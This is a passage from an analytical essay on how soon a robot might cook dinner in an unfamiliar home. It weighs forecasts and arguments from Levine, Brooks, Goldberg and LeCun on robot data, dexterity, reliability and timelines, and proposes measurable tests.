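The more informative figure would be how much practice the hundredth task needs compared with the first. Larchenko and colleagues gave Astra the lessons it had written down on earlier tasks, but they did not measure whether later tasks then took less practice. An experimenter could test this by giving Astra a series of kitchen tasks in random order and recording the time, tokens and demonstrations it needs to reach the same success rate on each. If the amounts stay level, the scaling argument applies to Astra as well, though with less preparation per task. If they fall steadily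 towards zero, Astra will need no more preparation for an unfamiliar dish than a competent cook does.

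## How soon it might be done

Forecasts of when a robot will be able to run a household differ by decades. Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, expects it around 2030. Rodney Brooks thinks it is "pure fantasy thinking" to believe that humanoid robots will do manual work as well as people within decades. Both are career roboticists with companies that would benefit if investors agreed with them.

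### Touch and the human hand

Brooks co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now has a company that builds wheeled warehouse robots. He argues in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies training humanoids on videos of people's hands are collecting the wrong data, because skilled handling depends on touch, which video doesn't record.

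He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb from an anaesthetic, and she fumbles with the matches, drops one she cannot pick up, and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.

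Brooks argues that collecting more film would not help, because machine learning succeeded elsewhere with data that engineers had first put into a suitable form. For speech recognition, they split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephony that keep what a listener needs, although the systems seem to learn everything from raw sound. They also arrange images so that neighbouring pixels stay together, and divide text into common pieces of words. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. Brooks also doubts that a machine should learn a policy, which chooses each movement afresh, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

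Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, predicts that the dexterity of robots in service will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He adds that robots' dexterity may still improve markedly by 2036. A robot cook may therefore be possible by then, because it doesn't need to do everything a human hand can.

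The match films are weaker evidence that a machine needs touch than they seem, because the woman did light the match, and she had just lost a sense she had relied on all her life. A machine that never had touch might learn to use other signs, such as how a carton bends. One of Brooks's readers mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires, but making dinner by 7:30 probably requires less than either.

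In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks also gives an example that counts against his own argument. He points out that anyone using a cheap reach grabber, with two plastic fingers and no touch at the tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. The person can feel some force through the handle, but most of the advantage must come from the brain. Tau's robot cooked a burger with a remote operator's guidance, which supports the same conclusion. Better policies could therefore achieve a lot with simple grippers, though touch may still matter for tight lids and twisting knives.

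His other objection is that a walking robot can hurt people when it falls. He advises staying at least three metres from a full-sized one, because its legs can swing hard when it loses its balance. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy, so a small robot's harmless falls are little evidence that a large one would be safe. Brooks expects that robots sold as humanoids will soon have wheels instead of legs. A wheeled robot would be safer in the couple's kitchen, but it would need help getting up the steps.

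### A gap of 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but he doubts that it will happen soon. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model, according to Goldberg (2025) in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*. A robot policy needs video paired with movement commands, and the largest teleoperation collection reported by then held about one year of such data. Many people and robots had recorded it in less than a year. At that rate, a collection as large as a chatbot's would take about 100,000 years.

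The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same and that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. The first assumption soon looked doubtful. In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist AI published *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which claimed 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years. About five months later, its *GEN-1* gave a figure of half a million hours, or 57 years. The company has an interest in impressing customers, and its recordings may include some that Goldberg would not count as robot data.

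How soon Generalist AI reaches Goldberg's figure depends almost entirely on how its collection grows. It will take about 1,600 years if the company keeps adding the same number of hours each month, but about five years if the collection keeps doubling every five or six months.

Closing the gap would also take a lot of money. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which would cost about $26 billion at the $30 an hour used earlier for people recording demonstrations. That is more than twice what General Motors spent on Cruise, and it excludes the robots, but it isn't an impossible sum for an industry that expects to sell robots to millions of homes. The recording would take 100,000 people working full-time more than four years. Finding enough variety might be harder, because the millionth hour of towel-folding adds very little.

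Goldberg considers three other sources of data. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but less well for handling objects, where an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat pictures. He prefers data from robots already at work. Engineers would combine learned models with conventional methods to make a robot reliable at one job, save everything it records, and gradually extend it to similar jobs.

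Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collects data from its parcel-sorting machines as they work. In four years the machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years' worth of data. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and people help out. A kitchen robot could improve in the same way if families would pay for one that still made mistakes. Dropping a parcel does less harm than dropping a pan of hot oil, so the first useful kitchen robots may wash up and lay the table rather than cook.

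Researchers have also got around part of the YouTube problem by filming work from the point of view of the person doing it. *HumanEgo* (2026) trained a robot to serve bread from such films. The robot succeeded half the time with about seven minutes of film and 95% of the time with 30 minutes. The same policy succeeded only 65% of the time when trained on 30 minutes of teleoperation, partly because people move more smoothly and waste less time when they use their own hands. However, this was a single short task, and bread is easy to pick up.

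*EgoScale* (2026) used much more video and robot hands with many joints. The robots handled objects better as the amount of human video grew. This is evidence against Brooks's view that video of hands is the wrong data, but it doesn't show how far the improvement will go. *EgoScale* also lists the limited abilities of current robot hands among the remaining obstacles. In a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), Goldberg still describes a massive shortage of data for robots, especially for manipulation.

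### LeCun and the four-year-old

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text leaves out most of what people and animals learn by watching the world and acting in it. He often compares a language model with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher the first time somebody asks, and no robot can do that in an arbitrary house. LeCun wants machines to learn to predict what will happen in the world, and he left Meta to found a company that builds models to do this.

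His comparison seems to conflict with Goldberg's. Generalist AI already has about 31 times as many hours of recordings as the four-year-old has spent awake. If a child can learn so much from 16,000 hours, robots may need better learning methods more than they need more data. Nobody knows when anyone will invent such methods, so the wait could be much shorter or much longer. The hours are not equivalent, though, because the child also chooses what to do, feels the result and inherits a brain shaped by evolution.

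LeCun's argument is less relevant to robots than it might seem, because few robot builders rely on language alone. Some already use world action models, and He and colleagues' success with one counts in favour of LeCun's approach and gives reason to expect faster progress. GPT-6 Astra's results are harder for LeCun to explain, because it is a general model with no robot training of its own, yet it completed 37% of the BEHAVIOR tasks after practice. But its slowness and failures with plugs are roughly what he would expect from a system that learned about the world mainly from text and pictures.

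### From usually to nearly always

If better data and methods produce a robot that usually succeeds at cooking dinner, it may still take years to make one that nearly always does. Andrej Karpathy, drawing on his time at Tesla, calls this the march of nines. In his experience, getting from 90% to 99% reliability takes about as much work as getting to 90% did, and so does each further nine. Driverless cars fit this description, since they impressed their passengers many years before the public could use them.

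Generalist AI's results suggest that robots' failure rates can sometimes fall quickly. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the company claims that GEN-1 succeeds 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for the previous model, and needs about an hour of robot data to learn a new one. If so, failures on those tasks fell from 36 in 100 to one in 100 in a single generation of models. But the company chose the tasks, and it told The Robot Report that some jobs would need more than 99% to be useful. Cooking dinner is one of those jobs, because a robot that succeeded at each of the 25 kitchen steps 99% of the time, without recovering from errors, would finish about 78% of its dinners.

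Reaching acceptable reliability could take less time in a kitchen than on the road, for two reasons. A robot can recover from some mistakes, such as dropping a spoon, but a car can't undo hitting somebody. A family might also accept a robot that ruined dinner once a month, while no city would accept a taxi that crashed that often. Neither reason applies to allergens or fires, so a maker would have to ensure the robot handled both safely before letting it use the hob unattended.

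In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks says he thinks new ideas take 10 to 20 years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and products usually take at least another 20 to spread. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and in August 2026 he was still writing about a driverless taxi that would not take him to his own door. These delays are good evidence about when most homes might have a robot cook. They matter less for the dinner task, because a machine could pass the test when only a hundred of them existed.

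Some people expect AI to shorten these delays by doing much of the robotics research itself. Language models have already done some of this work, for example on Wang and colleagues' library of robot skills. But robots have to try things in real kitchens, and AI researchers can't make the food cook faster. Suppose a ten-year programme is half thinking and programming and half physical trials. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the second, the programme takes five and a half years. To shorten it further, researchers would need more robots working in parallel or simulators good enough to replace many of the trials. Both are possible, and AI might help to build the simulators.

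### People who expect it within a few years

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Levine gave a median estimate of about five years, or around 2030, for robots that can run a household. The owner would tell such a robot once to have dinner ready at six, do the laundry and see to the shopping, and it would carry on for months. He thought the more important date was when robots become useful enough for people to start using them, because the robots would then collect the data they need to improve. He expected progress to be faster than it was for self-driving cars, since today's models start with some common sense and a robot can often correct a mistake and learn from it.

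This is the most relevant of the optimistic forecasts because it covers nearly the whole dinner task. It is a median, so Levine presumably thought the robots were about as likely to arrive after 2030 as before it. His company sells the models that such a robot would use. The company's later work has supported part of his case, since π0.7 learned to use an air fryer partly from spoken coaching, but the jobs in its published tests still lasted a few minutes, not the months of housekeeping he forecast.

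People who build whole robots have made bolder predictions, and they have a greater commercial interest. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, are among those who expect humanoids to be working as surgeons, factory workers or butlers within a few years. Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. The head of Figure, another humanoid company, wants one robot that can do millions of tasks instead of millions of different kinds of robot. Brooks also cites the head of a humanoid company who expects the machines to be in 10% of American households by 2030.

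That last forecast would require about 13 million robots. iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes worldwide, but it has been selling them since 2002, and a Roomba costs far less than a humanoid and only cleans floors. Even a perfect robot cook would probably not spread fast enough to meet the forecast.

Other makers are more cautious. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that humanoids are the right idea but the technology isn't ready. He compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. His caution deserves more weight than a forecast of riches, because he sells robots and would profit from enthusiasm too.

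Generalist AI extrapolates from recent gains. It plots how a model's errors fall as the model receives more data, then uses the curve to estimate how much more data a task needs. However, the curve predicts errors in the robot's next movement, not how often the robot completes a task.

Results from the BEHAVIOR competition allow a similar extrapolation for complete tasks. The winner's success rate rose from 12.4% to 48.2% in a year, which multiplied the odds by about 6.6. If the odds grew by the same factor each year, the rate would be about 86% in 2027 and 98% in 2028. With only two years of results, this is little better than a guess, and it would not apply to unfamiliar kitchens. Still, anyone who expects the simulated tasks to remain difficult for a decade needs a reason to think such rapid progress will stop.

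### How the sceptics' predictions have fared

Sceptics are often accused of calling tasks impossible just before machines do them. Marcus's five criteria from 2022 are a fair way to check this, since he wrote them down and gave a date.

The mathematical criterion has come closest to being met. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. announced that its agent, Gauss, had completed a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem in three weeks, with guidance from human experts. Marcus asked for a system that could formalize proofs from the literature in general. Coding agents can now write programs much longer than 10,000 lines, but nobody has shown that they reliably do so without bugs, and few human programmers do either. Models can also answer detailed questions about novels and films, but Marcus and Musk never agreed on rules for judging whether they do so reliably enough.

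A lenient judge might therefore already give Musk's side three of the four criteria that don't require a body, while a strict one might give it none. Either way, machines have come much closer to meeting those four than most people expected in 2022. On the cooking criterion, however, no published test shows a robot working as a competent cook in arbitrary kitchens, even by a lenient standard.

Brooks, too, has been more accurate about physical tasks than intellectual ones. In 2018 he was "supremely confident" that no AI program would meet the requirements for a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for more than 50 years. He mentioned the compulsory swimming test as a joke, but the academic part of that forecast already looks doubtful. He also listed reading a book and real manipulation, such as taking keys out of a pocket without looking, among the things that AI could hardly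 do. The entry on manipulation has held up far better.

Brooks's dated predictions about robots have mostly been right. In 2018 he said that no laboratory would show a robot delivering a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door before 2025, and that none would show one getting around almost any American home, with its clutter and steps, before 2026. In his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he reports no plausible demonstration of either. Physical Intelligence's robots have tidied homes that were new to them, but they move on wheels, so they don't meet his condition about steps.

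Brooks says he was slightly too optimistic overall. However, he scores these predictions himself, and most take the form "no earlier than" a given date. Such a prediction counts as correct even if the event never happens, so a long run of successes shows that he can recognise exaggerated claims, but not that he can predict whether something will happen in 2035 or 2060.

Progress on smaller physical tasks has been faster. Brooks's essay recommends a list of fifteen challenges for humanoids by his colleague Benjie Holson, all within the ability of an eight-year-old. Three months later, in December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that a model trained further on recordings of each task had done several of them, including using a key and washing a greasy frying pan. Holson had not called the tasks impossible, and doing a task on film is far from doing it reliably in any kitchen.

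The complaint is therefore fair about computer work but only partly fair about manual work. Any list of tasks that machines cannot do will get shorter over time, because it includes only tasks they cannot yet do, so it is more useful to look at how quickly each kind of task comes off the list.

### What general AI forecasts measure

Most forecasts of AGI are about something other than when a machine will cook dinner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked its panel about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record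 of prediction.

That definition doesn't include cooks, so a machine could meet it without being able to open a jar. A machine could also make dinner every night without ever outperforming 90% of lawyers. The late dates mostly reflect how demanding the definition is, so a sceptic can't use them as evidence that a machine able to cook dinner is just as far off.

Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts, has a question that includes physical work. To count as the "first general AI system", a machine must pass a long conversational test and do well on academic questions and programming problems. Given suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. In July 2026 the median date among about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. The site's separate question on "weakly general AI", which includes no physical task, had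 a median of August 2028.

Assembling the model car tests fine handling and the ability to follow a long plan, which cooking also requires. But the car's parts are rigid and come with instructions, and the robot can pause without burning anything. The rules also require only one successful demonstration, so an unreliable machine could pass.

Forecasts about housework itself are rarer. In 2023 Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan how much of the time people spend on domestic work could be automated. The average answer was 39% within ten years. Grocery shopping had the highest figure, at 59%, and physical childcare the lowest, at 21%. These are estimates of time saved, so online shopping would count. So would a robot that chopped vegetables but left the frying to a person, though it would not pass the dinner test.

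| Forecast | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, 2025 | Robots that run a household by themselves | 2030 (median) |
| Head of a humanoid company, cited by Brooks | Humanoids in 10% of American households | 2030 |
| Brooks, 2018 | An expensive robot that can get around almost any American home | Not before 2030 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030–2040 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | General AI, including assembly of a model car | October 2032 (median) |
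| Brooks, 2025 | Robots in service with dexterity close to a human hand's | After 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI better than top professionals at mainly non-physical work | 2047 or 2050 (medians) |

None of these forecasts covers every stage of the dinner task at the reliability a household needs. Levine's comes closest, but he didn't say how often the robot could fail. He and Brooks also disagree less than their language suggests. Robots' dexterity could still be pathetic compared with that of human hands in 2036, as Brooks expects, and a robot with two-fingered grippers could still make a decent chicken and rice.

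### What would change a fair-minded person's mind

Some results in the next few years would clearly favour one side. The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but anyone with a view on the question could write down their own before the results arrive.

| What to watch | Would suggest a short wait | Would suggest a long wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requested dinners in 30 unfamiliar kitchens, with an independent judge and no help | 80 or more succeed by the end of 2028 | Fewer than 20 succeed by the end of 2029 |
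| Practice that a robot needs for its hundredth dish | Less than a tenth of what the first dish needed | More than half |
| Ten times as much training data | Failures in unfamiliar kitchens fall by at least half | Failures fall by less than a tenth |
| The same dinners with skilled people steering the robot | 95 or more succeed | Fewer than 50 succeed |
| 20-item shopping trips in an open supermarket the robot has no map of | It brings back at least 18 correct items on nine trips in ten | It brings back fewer than half the items |
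| Human help for robots in paying households | Less than once a week in each home | Still every day after two years of service |

The first row covers only the cooking, with the ingredients already in the house. A result of 80 out of 100 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 71% to 87%, far short of what a family needs. But it would come from kitchens new to the robot, and no published result comes close. It would make Levine's date look reasonable for cooking, though perhaps not for shopping. Fewer than 20 successes by the end of 2029 would mean that three more years of larger models and far more data had not solved the basic problem.

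The trial in which people steer the robot would do most to settle the argument between Brooks and Levine, and a company could run it now. If skilled operators can make 95 dinners out of 100 through a robot's cameras and grippers, the robot's body is good enough and the remaining problem is the policy, which more data and better training may solve fairly quickly. If they fail at more than half, even a perfect policy might not work well enough until somebody builds better hands. The researchers could then give the operators a sense of touch through their controls and repeat the trial. If successes rose from 50 to 80, Brooks would be right that touch is a large part of what is missing.
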